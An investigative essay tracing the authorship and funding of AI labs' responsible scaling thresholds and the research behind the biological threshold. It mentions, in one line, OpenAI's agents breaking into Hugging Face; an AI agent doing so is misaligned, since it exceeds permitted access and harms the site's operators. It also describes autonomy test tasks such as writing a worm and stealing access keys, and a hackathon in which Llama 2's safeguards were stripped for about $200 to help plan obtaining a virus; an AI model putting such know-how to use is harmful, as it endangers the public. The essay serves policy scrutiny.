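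Karnofsky also had a financial conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. One reader of the February post warned that AI companies could end up with self-regulation "mostly optimized to appear helpful", to keep governments out. Karnofsky answered that his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge wasn't legally binding, and none of her OpenAI shares. He said he might limit himself to giving advice, or might decide that the conflict ruled out working on standards at all. He also pointed out that company employees, whose conflict was more direct, would be giving advice too. Such an interest would tend to produce lenient standards, the opposite of what Sacks fears from Open Philanthropy.

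Karnofsky (2026) gave the fullest account of his aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that in 2023 he "collaborated with METR to develop and pitch" the basic idea of these policies. Speaking only for himself, he gave three goals.

The first goal was to make companies prepare protections faster. A company that has said publicly that it isn't safe to train a model with certain abilities without certain protections should try hard to get those protections ready, if only because falling short would be embarrassing. The second goal was to try out practices that governments could later adopt. Karnofsky thought it would be easier to require a safeguard that many developers already used. If politicians cared a lot about AI risk, the voluntary practices could become a minimum for regulation, and if they didn't, those practices might be the best anyone could get. The third goal was wider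 agreement about which abilities are dangerous and what to do about them, with tests linked more closely to threat models.

Karnofsky added that a large voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. This claim calls for some caution because he made it while defending the removal of Anthropic's pause commitment. METR's original post provides some support for the claim, since it included an exception that let a developer continue in some circumstances if its rivals wouldn't stop, provided it openly admitted that continuing was unsafe. But METR also wrote that for the most extreme abilities a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely.

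The second goal partly confirms what Sacks suspects, since an Open Philanthropy executive did hope that company policies would lead to regulation. But the idea was public. METR said in the same post that it expected voluntary commitments to be inadequate, and that company policies could be practice for national laws and international enforcement.

Christiano probably did most of the design, while Karnofsky seems to have helped explain it and persuade people to adopt it. METR credited Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design" and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter, a METR staff member, for help with "framing and language". Karnofsky's word "pitch" also suggests that he worked on persuasion.

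### Anthropic's first policy, September 2023

Anthropic was working from METR's ideas, although its policy took effect on 19 September, a week before METR published its post. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the general framework, and in the policy it thanked the group for "substantial advice and collaboration". METR had been consulting several parties before publishing anything, and it offered sample wording for each part of a policy.

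Anthropic added a set of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model could reach level 3 (ASL-3) in either of two ways.

A model would qualify on grounds of misuse if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. Anthropic started with biological weapons, and planned to work out the threat models and the relevant abilities with "world-class biosecurity experts", whom it didn't name. It hadn't finished this work, and it admitted disagreements about "every layer" of the problem, including which threat models were right and how much extra risk was too much. In 2023, the biological threshold was a general description that didn't specify a score.

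The autonomy threshold was much more exact. A model would reach ASL-3 if it passed at least half of a set of tasks that an expert could each do in roughly two to eight hours. Anthropic gave five provisional examples:

- copying Anthropic's own programming interface to steal customers' access keys
- writing a simple AI-driven worm that spreads to badly secured machines
- retraining an open model so that it insults anyone who asks its birthday
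- breaking into a flawed server to get free access
- adding a feature to a piece of web software

With five tasks, a model had to pass three to reach half. It passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, so even a model with a 10% chance on each try would pass about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Anthropic chose this generous pass mark because it thought a model that could do something occasionally could probably learn to do it reliably. It also planned to repeat the tests after each fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It intended the tests to give warning while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the real danger level.

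Anthropic developed these autonomy tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, and asked ARC to help check how difficult the tests were. This is the closest link between an outside group and a specific threshold in any of the early documents. For security against theft, Anthropic drew on an unfinished report by Sella Nevo of RAND, Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs, and others.

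Anthropic's policy lists no employee as an author. According to Wikipedia's *Draft:Sam McCandlish*, co-founder Sam McCandlish was the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes sure the company keeps its commitments, until another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, took over in October 2024. That role makes McCandlish a likely contributor to the policy, but it doesn't prove that he wrote any of the text.

The people who had to approve the policy are better known. Anthropic's board approved it, and one of the four directors, Luke Muehlhauser, worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser, posting as "lukeprog", later credited company RSPs to dozens of people working behind the scenes. The board also had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before making any change, and the trust's first five trustees included Christiano and Matheny. People with ties to Open Philanthropy could therefore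 have objected to thresholds they disliked, but there is no public record that any of them did.

### RAND and the executive order, October 2023

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, six weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect. The order required companies to tell the government about their training and safety testing of "dual-use foundation models". The definition listed three kinds of dangerous ability: substantially helping non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. These abilities are close to those in the companies' threat models.

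Until officials wrote better criteria, however, the order's reporting rule applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The amount of computing used in training is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do. The order also didn't require companies to add safeguards when a model became dangerous, so it had no equivalent of the "then" in an if-then rule. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

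Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a major part in drafting the executive order. Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reported that some RAND staff worried about the organisation's role after it took money from Open Philanthropy. In a 2024 letter to RAND, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited Politico and wrote that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in Section 4, which contains the safety provisions. He added that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's technology and security centre, had made to Congress in September 2023.

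Cruz was hostile to the order. His letter treats it as a plan to control speech and calls the government's proposed safety standards "woke". But RAND didn't deny taking part. Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, a few days before Biden signed the order, that RAND was helping the White House to draft it. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements can be true if his staff did the work.

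The more important disagreement is about whose ideas RAND was writing down. Governments often ask research organisations to turn official priorities into workable rules, but an AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone further. The researcher called RAND the "initial recommender" of key provisions and said this made it an "influence operation", according to a passage reproduced by Liberty Nation, a conservative site. RAND's spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said its purpose was to research important topics and share the results, DailyAI reported in *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). By Cruz's account, though, a RAND spokesperson trying to play down its role said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, which is fairly close to what the researcher alleged.

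An organisation that Open Philanthropy funded helped write federal AI policy, so Sacks was right to see a connection there. But the order came too late to have shaped Anthropic's first thresholds, which RAND influenced through its work on security.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Seoul and RAND's security levels

OpenAI published the trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, under the company's name. The Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was responsible for it. OpenAI graded models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. With safeguards in place, a model had to score Medium or lower for OpenAI to release it, and High or lower for OpenAI to continue developing it.

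A model could reach High for weapons by giving someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, enough help to create such a threat. Anthropic's CB-1 is based on much the same fear. Persuasion wasn't in Anthropic's policy. It had been in the May 2023 table, which two OpenAI employees had helped to write, and OpenAI dropped it as a category in April 2025.

Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Anca Dragan, Helen King and Allan Dafoe, all of Google DeepMind, announced it. Dafoe was the last-named author of the May 2023 paper, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. The company called its thresholds "critical capability levels" and set them for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would reach one of the biosecurity levels if it could significantly help a non-expert develop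 a known biological threat. At first, Google DeepMind described possible safeguards without committing to particular ones at particular levels.

Four days later, at the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced commitments from sixteen companies. The companies promised to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable unless they could reduce it enough, but they could choose which dangers to consider and where to set the thresholds. The commitments spread this design, but again list no individual author.

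RAND published its report on protecting model weights on 30 May 2024. Its six authors included Nevo, Lahav and Alstott. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers working on a modest scale, and level 3 criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 is the SL4 in Anthropic's recommendation for CB-2, and level 5 should stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels measure how well a company protects a model, so they belong with a framework's safeguards. A company still has to decide which abilities require which level.

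| Date | Document | Authors or contributors, with employers at the time | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Paper by Shevlane and colleagues | 21 authors: 10 at Google DeepMind, 2 at OpenAI, 1 at Anthropic, 8 at universities and non-profits | Nine dangerous capabilities to test for |
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | No named author; Biden administration and seven companies | A promise to test for weapons, cyber and self-replication risks |
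| 19 September 2023 | First RSP, by Anthropic | No named author; advice from Christiano (ARC), ARC Evals, and Nevo (RAND) and Lahav (Pattern Labs) on security | The first company thresholds |
| 26 September 2023 | Post by METR | ARC Evals; credits Christiano (ARC), Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy) and Painter (ARC Evals) | The general if-then design |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden's executive order | White House, with drafts from RAND staff | Reporting above 10²⁶ training operations |
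| December 2023 | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Preparedness team, under Madry | Four levels in each of four areas |
| 17 May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind; announced by Dragan, King and Dafoe | Critical capability levels |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | No named author; British and South Korean governments and 16 companies | A promise by each company to set thresholds |
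| 30 May 2024 | Report on securing model weights | Nevo and Alstott (RAND), Lahav (Pattern Labs) and three others | Five security levels |

### Who chose the design and who chose the levels

The if-then design came mainly from Christiano and ARC Evals, with help from Karnofsky, while the companies set the levels. METR's post gave bioweapons and self-replication as examples of dangerous abilities, but no scores or pass marks. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that he had assumed the companies "knew better than I did what was achievable" and would push back against anything that wasn't. The differences between the first frameworks also suggest that each company made its own choices. If all three had copied a text from METR, OpenAI wouldn't have had a persuasion category, and the autonomy thresholds would look more alike.

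The design did affect the content somewhat. METR's two examples were also the two areas that Anthropic had developed furthest, and people who invent a format are likely to influence what goes into it. But both dangers were already in the White House commitments, which METR cited when it explained self-replication. By September 2023 METR, the companies and the government were all working from much the same list, so it's hard to say who influenced whom.

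Karnofsky's own influence is easiest to see in the safeguards. He accepts responsibility for emphasising the protection of model weights, and now questions whether that was the best part of security to prioritise. He says he also shared the early habit of working out from a threat model which protections would make the risk low, without checking whether a company could realistically build them.

Many people from the effective altruism movement worked at the companies, and Christiano had led safety research at OpenAI before he founded ARC. Company staff wrote the thresholds, which makes it less likely that a grant paid for the wording, but the movement's ideas could still have shaped it.

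### Karnofsky rewrites the policy

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. According to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, he planned to study which AI abilities could raise the risk of a catastrophe, how to spot them early and what protections they would need. These are roughly the questions a safety framework covers, and he described the work as a continuation of what he had been doing for about a year.

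That autumn Karnofsky began spending a lot of time advising Anthropic on its policy, and in January 2025 he joined the company full-time with the policy as his main job. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists revisions from October 2024 and from March and May 2025. Version 3.0 made the major change on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky says he had pushed for this change for about a year and led the work on it, and he takes "significant responsibility" for the move away from a commitment to pause.

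Karnofsky's main complaint about the old policy was that its next levels were out of reach. People generally understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of building models that needed this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without stopping or nearly stopping development, possibly for years. RAND's work supported this view by describing its fifth security level as "currently not possible".

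Karnofsky also thought the policy was making it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, at great cost to the business. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models hadn't crossed them. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls, but outsiders can judge that only from his word and the published evidence.

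Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic alone wouldn't have achieved much either, because some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. He also thinks it would have failed as a warning, because he expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can't show that its models are safe but can't convince the public that they're dangerous. A company that paused during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm.

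Version 3 therefore separates jobs that the old thresholds had combined. Besides its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety work it thinks it can finish and regular reports on the risks of its models. Karnofsky argues that staff will work harder towards a goal they can reach. He credits the old policy with a partial success of this kind, the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. He thinks Anthropic wouldn't have made them so robust without something like the RSP, though he isn't sure they were worth the effort.

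Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Karnofsky, led the effort to remove the strictest limit on AI companies. This fits better with Williams's worry that the movement has grown too close to the industry than with the idea that Open Philanthropy was trying to impose strict limits. By then Anthropic was paying Karnofsky, and his wife was its president, so the change also served his family's financial interests. He says he made the change to reduce risk and hopes other companies will adopt similar policies. He doesn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

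## How much effective-altruist money reached the people who wrote them?

Open Philanthropy funded most of the outside groups that worked on the thresholds or supplied tests for them. Its traceable grants to four of those groups total about $66 million. At least 60% of that came after Anthropic published the first safety framework, and very little of it was specifically for thresholds or tests. METR, which did the most to design the if-then approach, got less from Open Philanthropy than the critics suggest. In 2023, the biggest known backers of its team were Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute.

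Open Philanthropy mostly recommended grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid them. Many grants therefore appear in both organisations' records.

### The team that became METR

Open Philanthropy lists only two grants to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began: $265,000 and $1.25 million, both from 2022 and both for general support, so ARC could decide how to spend them. The larger one covered two years, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, which describes ARC's work as research on aligning AI with human interests and doesn't mention testing models for dangerous abilities. Some of the money may still have paid for the testing team.

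That team soon had its own, larger source of funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) listed $3,247,000 for ARC's "Evals Team", the largest sum in the fund's round for the first half of 2023. Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute funded the round. Six advisers estimated how much good extra money would do at each applicant, an algorithm turned their estimates into suggested grants, and the two funders could then adjust the amounts. The fund warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons, so the figure is what the donors intended to pay.

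In August 2023, a month before METR publicly described responsible scaling policies, the team got another $220,000 from the Longtermism Fund (2023). Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on catastrophic risks, had recommended the grant because of ARC Evals' "strong plan for contributing to AI governance". The grant was small, but its date and stated purpose match the work on thresholds better than those of either Open Philanthropy grant.

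These four grants total just under $5 million. Open Philanthropy's share is about 30%, even counting everything it gave to ARC as a whole. Critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt include Tallinn in the same network as Moskovitz, and by that broad definition nearly all of the team's known early money came from the network. But other donors gave the testing team more than twice as much as Open Philanthropy did, which makes it harder to blame Open Philanthropy in particular.

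The grant records also leave out staff time, which may have been Open Philanthropy's most direct contribution. Holden Karnofsky spent time on METR's idea in 2023 while still employed at Open Philanthropy.

### Who has funded METR since then?

METR received its first very large donation in October 2024, ten months after it took its present name. The Audacious Project, a group of donors based at TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project by METR and RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), which is more than three times the known early funding of its team. The donors include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott, the Emerson Collective and the Skoll Foundation, though METR doesn't say which of them paid for Canary. The project's goal is that by 2027 any new AI system can go through rigorous safety tests before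 release, according to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024).

On its website, METR thanks a range of other supporters. Some have no obvious connection to effective altruism, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. Others are closer to the movement, including Longview, the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 METR got $548,000 of Tallinn's money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, an online database entry still marked as needing attention. Most of the sum was a matching pledge.

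METR doesn't name Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving among its donors, but its list ends with "many others", so it may still have received their money. Coefficient Giving also said in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it advised more than 20 people who give significant amounts to AI safety. If one of them gave to METR on its advice, the grant would appear under that person's name. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but because it could have, a search of Open Philanthropy's grants can't settle how much influence it has over METR's funding.

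METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for general research and for testing particular models. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, listed this free access as an example of the conflicting incentives it faces. She also said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR no longer accepts donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

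Barnes gave another reason why METR needs a lot of money, which is that judging the companies' safety arguments requires staff who could otherwise work for those companies, and AI salaries are soaring. METR is short of these staff, whom the companies can pay the most, and it gets no income from the companies.

### RAND and GovAI

RAND got far more than ARC. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. He used it for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Matheny also controlled the biosecurity gift that Politico put at $10 million that autumn. Open Philanthropy later listed a $14 million gift for this purpose, covering research on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness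 and training for people to work in the field.

RAND received another $10.5 million in October 2023, the month President Biden signed the executive order that RAND staff had helped draft. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* shows that Matheny divided the money among the training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. Luke Muehlhauser, one of the directors who had approved Anthropic's first policy, recommended the gift.

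Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records another $2.5 million for RAND's training and research programmes in April 2024, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records the same amount for a similar mix in May 2025. RAND also received $6 million for its Technology and Security Policy Center some time after July 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. That gift is probably the closest in subject to AI thresholds, but it came too late to influence the executive order or RAND's report on protecting model weights.

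Open Philanthropy let Matheny choose how to spend all these gifts, which makes it less likely that the funder was paying for particular conclusions. But it did so because it admired his earlier work on technology and security, so it must have had a fair idea of what he would do with the money.

GovAI had a small part in the early documents, contributing only two authors to the May 2023 paper. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025, worth almost $13 million, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* adds $2.8 million. Only about $3 million of this came before the 2023 grant. Most of that was a two-year, $2.5 million grant to build the field of AI governance research, which Open Philanthropy sent through the Centre for Effective Altruism. GovAI also received $315,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund round that supported ARC Evals.

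The year on a grant can mislead about when the money came. Open Philanthropy listed its 2023 grant to GovAI at $1.5 million after an update in March 2024. Good Ventures lists the same grant at $3 million, after another update that July. At least half of the grant therefore came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their first thresholds.

### The makers of the tests

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, created the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well AI models can solve practical problems in virology. Open Philanthropy has given SecureBio at least $8 million, mostly for work other than the test. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* records $3.43 million in February 2025 for a programme that looks for new pathogens through genetic sequencing. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio Pathogen Early Warning Project* records another $570,000 for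 a related early-warning project.

Only one of these grants, for $37,000 in March 2025, was specifically for an AI test. It paid for a study of how experts working as a group would do on the virology test, according to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. Their results would be a fairer comparison for AI models than those of experts working alone. The grant is less than half a per cent of the $8 million. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records $4 million in November 2024 that SecureBio could use for any of its work over three years, so it may have spent some of that on AI tests too.

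Open Philanthropy also paid for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Coefficient Giving says it supported Percy Liang at Stanford University to create Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and supported LAB-Bench, which developers use when they test for biological risks. It doesn't say how much either received. Both benchmarks appeared in 2024, after the first thresholds, so they could affect whether a company decides a model has crossed a threshold, but not how the company first worded the threshold.

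The table divides Open Philanthropy's traceable grants at September 2023, when Anthropic's first policy took effect. It gives a range where the date of a grant or of an increase in it is uncertain. It leaves out the benchmarks. It also leaves out at least one early grant to SecureBio and one 2025 grant to GovAI, whose amounts are unclear.

| Recipient | Up to September 2023 | Later | Main purposes |
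|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | $1.5 million | None listed | General support |
| RAND | $15.5–19.5 million | $21.5–25.5 million | Biosecurity, technology policy, training |
| GovAI | $3.1–4.6 million | $11.2–12.7 million | General support, building the field |
| SecureBio | $0–0.6 million | $7.5–8 million | Pandemic early warning, general support |

The later money can't have shaped the first thresholds, unless people were already writing with future grants in mind. It could have affected the revisions, and it paid for some of the people and tests that companies now rely on.

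### Investors, relatives and trustees

The donors also have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in its first funding round in 2021, and Karnofsky had advised Moskovitz to do so. About a year later, Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through FTX for non-voting shares. Tallinn says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, but didn't want investors' desire for profit to strongly influence their early strategy.

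In 2017, Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was still a non-profit, and Karnofsky joined its board. He left in 2021, two years before OpenAI published its thresholds.

Thresholds that stifled AI development would have hurt Moskovitz's and Tallinn's own investments. Those investments are better evidence for the suspicion that people in this network might go easy on Anthropic.

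Karnofsky links nearly all of these organisations. He was an unpaid adviser to METR while he was Open Philanthropy's Director of AI Strategy, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*. METR disclosed his marriage to Anthropic's president and his financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers can take this into account, but the conflict of interest remains, because METR was taking advice from someone whose family stood to gain from the success of two companies whose models it tested. Another former Open Philanthropy employee, Ajeya Cotra, is now on METR's technical staff.

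At least three of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust led organisations with close financial ties to Open Philanthropy. Christiano headed ARC, Matheny headed RAND, and Zach Robinson, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the American arm of Effective Ventures, an umbrella organisation for effective-altruist projects. In one grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $23 million to the Effective Ventures Foundation for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two trustees, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, came from global health and development.

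This is a striking overlap for a body with power over a company's board. It shows that Anthropic trusted people from the same circles as its early investors. It is much weaker evidence about the thresholds, since there is no sign that the trustees changed them.

### Does METR depend on Anthropic's share price?

Kevin Bass argues that METR depends on Anthropic's success because Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares. By his figures, the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later, and they make up most of the foundation's portfolio. He says Good Ventures is by far the main funder of the organisations around Anthropic. He argues that many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did, so METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

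If the share figures are right, Moskovitz's foundation has a large financial stake in Anthropic, but Bass still needs to show that METR depends heavily on the foundation. The grant records and METR's own list of donors don't support that, and Pew, Packard and the British government would be very unlikely to collapse if Anthropic failed.

The line about the payroll is simply wrong if METR's account of its funding is accurate.

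A weaker version of the claim is better supported. Tallinn invested in Anthropic, and he has more to give away when AI companies do well. But the $548,000 he gave in 2025 was about 3% of the size of the Audacious grant. METR's dependence on the companies for free model access is a bigger worry, because Anthropic could withdraw that access at any time, whatever its shares were worth.

Bass's argument fits Redwood Research, another non-profit, much better. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI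 fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned.

If that happens, Bass's claim could become true. METR's ban on gifts from company employees should keep out most of the direct donations. The ban would be harder to apply to pooled funds, which METR accepts, because they mix money from many donors.

### Weiss-Blatt's $2.9 billion

All of these sums are much smaller than Weiss-Blatt's total of about $2.9 billion for the wider network, which is far above the figure of more than $1 billion that Fortune attributed to her in 2025. Her $2.9 billion combines past grants, transfers and projected spending, which don't really belong in one sum. A transfer can be counted twice, once when a donor gives money to an intermediary and again when the intermediary passes it on. Projected spending hasn't happened yet, so it can't have paid for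 anything written in 2023.

The $2.9 billion figure isn't absurd as a rough measure of the money in AI safety as a whole. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists spent $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023, about twenty times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. This implies that they spent $450–750 million on AI safety in 2024. At that rate, $2.9 billion would last about four to six and a half years.

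Very little of it has to do with thresholds, though. The $66 million that Open Philanthropy gave to ARC, RAND, GovAI and SecureBio is about 2% of Weiss-Blatt's total, and the part given before Anthropic's first policy is less than 1%. Even that part went largely to biosecurity, training and general support. The two grants made specifically to ARC's testing team in 2023, neither from Open Philanthropy, come to $3.5 million, or about 0.1% of that total.

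But small grants can have a large influence. A handful of people can write a safety policy in a few months, and if the companies adopt it, it may matter more than a research programme that costs a hundred times as much. Weiss-Blatt's total and the small size of the grants are therefore both poor guides to who influenced the thresholds.

### What Open Philanthropy takes credit for

Open Philanthropy has been fairly open about wanting this kind of influence. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list policy work that the organisation values, "some but not all of which we have funded". The list includes the development of the if-then structure for safety policies by Anthropic, METR, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, a British government department and the Carnegie Endowment. They don't say which of these Open Philanthropy paid. They praise the if-then approach and perhaps claim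 to have helped, but they don't say that the grants produced it.

Coefficient Giving makes bolder claims in its 2025 appeal to donors, but mainly about testing and security. It calls Cybench a "key fixture" in the tests models go through before release. It also says it supported RAND's work on who might steal model weights and how. Anthropic's security standards draw on that work, so the support for RAND matters more to the safety frameworks than the sums suggest. Coefficient Giving wrote the appeal to persuade people to give at least $250,000 a year, so it had a strong incentive to present past grants as successes.

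In the same appeal, Open Philanthropy concedes that it and Good Ventures supply a "concentrated share" of the money for AI safety, and says that other funders could correct their blind spots. It adds that many of the best groups don't want most of their funding to come from a single source. Open Philanthropy evidently sees a risk in its own dominance, although it mentions this as a reason for others to give.

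Berger and Oehlsen respond to the suspicion that Open Philanthropy pays for agreement. They cite two papers on AI and biological weapons by groups it had funded. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens, while the other, from RAND, found that models at the time didn't substantially increase the risk of an attack. They also cite an essay contest on AI risk in which Open Philanthropy gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its views.

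These are good examples of a funder tolerating unwelcome answers, but Open Philanthropy still chose the question. Berger and Oehlsen write that its work focuses on the "highest-stakes risks", such as catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and that they are often sceptical of regulation aimed at smaller harms. A researcher could take its money and conclude that AI adds little to the danger of bioweapons, but would have had a harder time getting a grant if they thought bioweapons were the wrong thing to study.

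## Where did the biological threshold come from, and has testing supported it?

The idea that a lack of expertise keeps most people from making biological weapons predates chatbots, and the US government paid for some of the main work on it. The claim that AI could supply the missing expertise was new in 2023. A research group with Open Philanthropy funding published two of the best-known papers making this claim, and Anthropic reached a similar view through its own tests.

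Later trials have only partly supported the claim. Recent models clearly help people answer hard biology questions and probably help them write better plans. But in the largest laboratory trial, models didn't significantly help beginners do the practical work. That trial used models from mid-2025, and today's best models are far more capable.

### What governments had already worked out

The biosafety levels that inspired Anthropic's AI Safety Levels date from 1984, when two US health agencies published them in a manual for laboratories. The four levels require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic's policy similarly requires stricter precautions for AI models with more dangerous abilities. But biosafety levels mainly protect laboratory workers and the public from accidents. They have little to do with whether an amateur could build a weapon, so they influenced the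 form of Anthropic's policy much more than its biological threshold.

A closer ancestor of the threshold is *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, which the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published in 2018. A committee of scientists ranked the ways someone might misuse new tools for building and altering organisms, considering how easy each tool was to use, how well the result would work as a weapon, what expertise and resources an attacker would need, and how well governments could prevent or respond to an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI later based their biological thresholds on the attacker's need for expertise. Open Philanthropy was already funding biosecurity research in 2018, but the Department of Defense commissioned this study.

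People who worry about AI and bioweapons often mention Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult also tried to use biological weapons and failed. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, attributes that failure to a lack of understanding, which a chatbot might have corrected. But the cult had a virologist with a PhD, so its failure could also mean that practical skill and organisation matter more than facts.

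There are few other cases to learn from. The RAND researchers counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, about 0.02%, and the biological attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each. This suggests that biological attacks are hard or unattractive for terrorists, but it doesn't show which obstacle stops them or what would happen if AI removed one.

### A classroom and a hackathon

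Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the non-profit SecureBio, co-wrote both early papers. One of them, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023), described an exercise in one of his classes. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named several viruses that experts also worry about and gave advice on obtaining them.

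The researchers called this a "qualitative classroom exercise", not a rigorous experiment, and wrote that chatbots couldn't yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process. Even so, they concluded that AI could make catastrophic biological risks worse, and recommended that outside specialists test any model larger than GPT-3 before its release. They did not acknowledge any funder.

Open Philanthropy did pay for the second paper, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The researchers held a hackathon with Llama 2, a model anyone could download from Meta. Participants had one to three hours to work out how to obtain a dangerous historical virus. They could question both the original model, which usually refused, and a version without its safeguards, which usually helped. The researchers considered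 none of the resulting plans completely feasible, but they thought several participants had made impressive progress.

The hackathon's most solid finding was about the model's safeguards, which someone had removed for about $200. The researchers estimated that training such a model from scratch would cost $3–6 million. They proposed that developers who release a model's weights be liable for any catastrophe that follows and be required to carry insurance. The paper appeared in October 2023, a month after Anthropic's first policy, so it can't have inspired that policy's biological threshold.

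### Anthropic hires Gryphon

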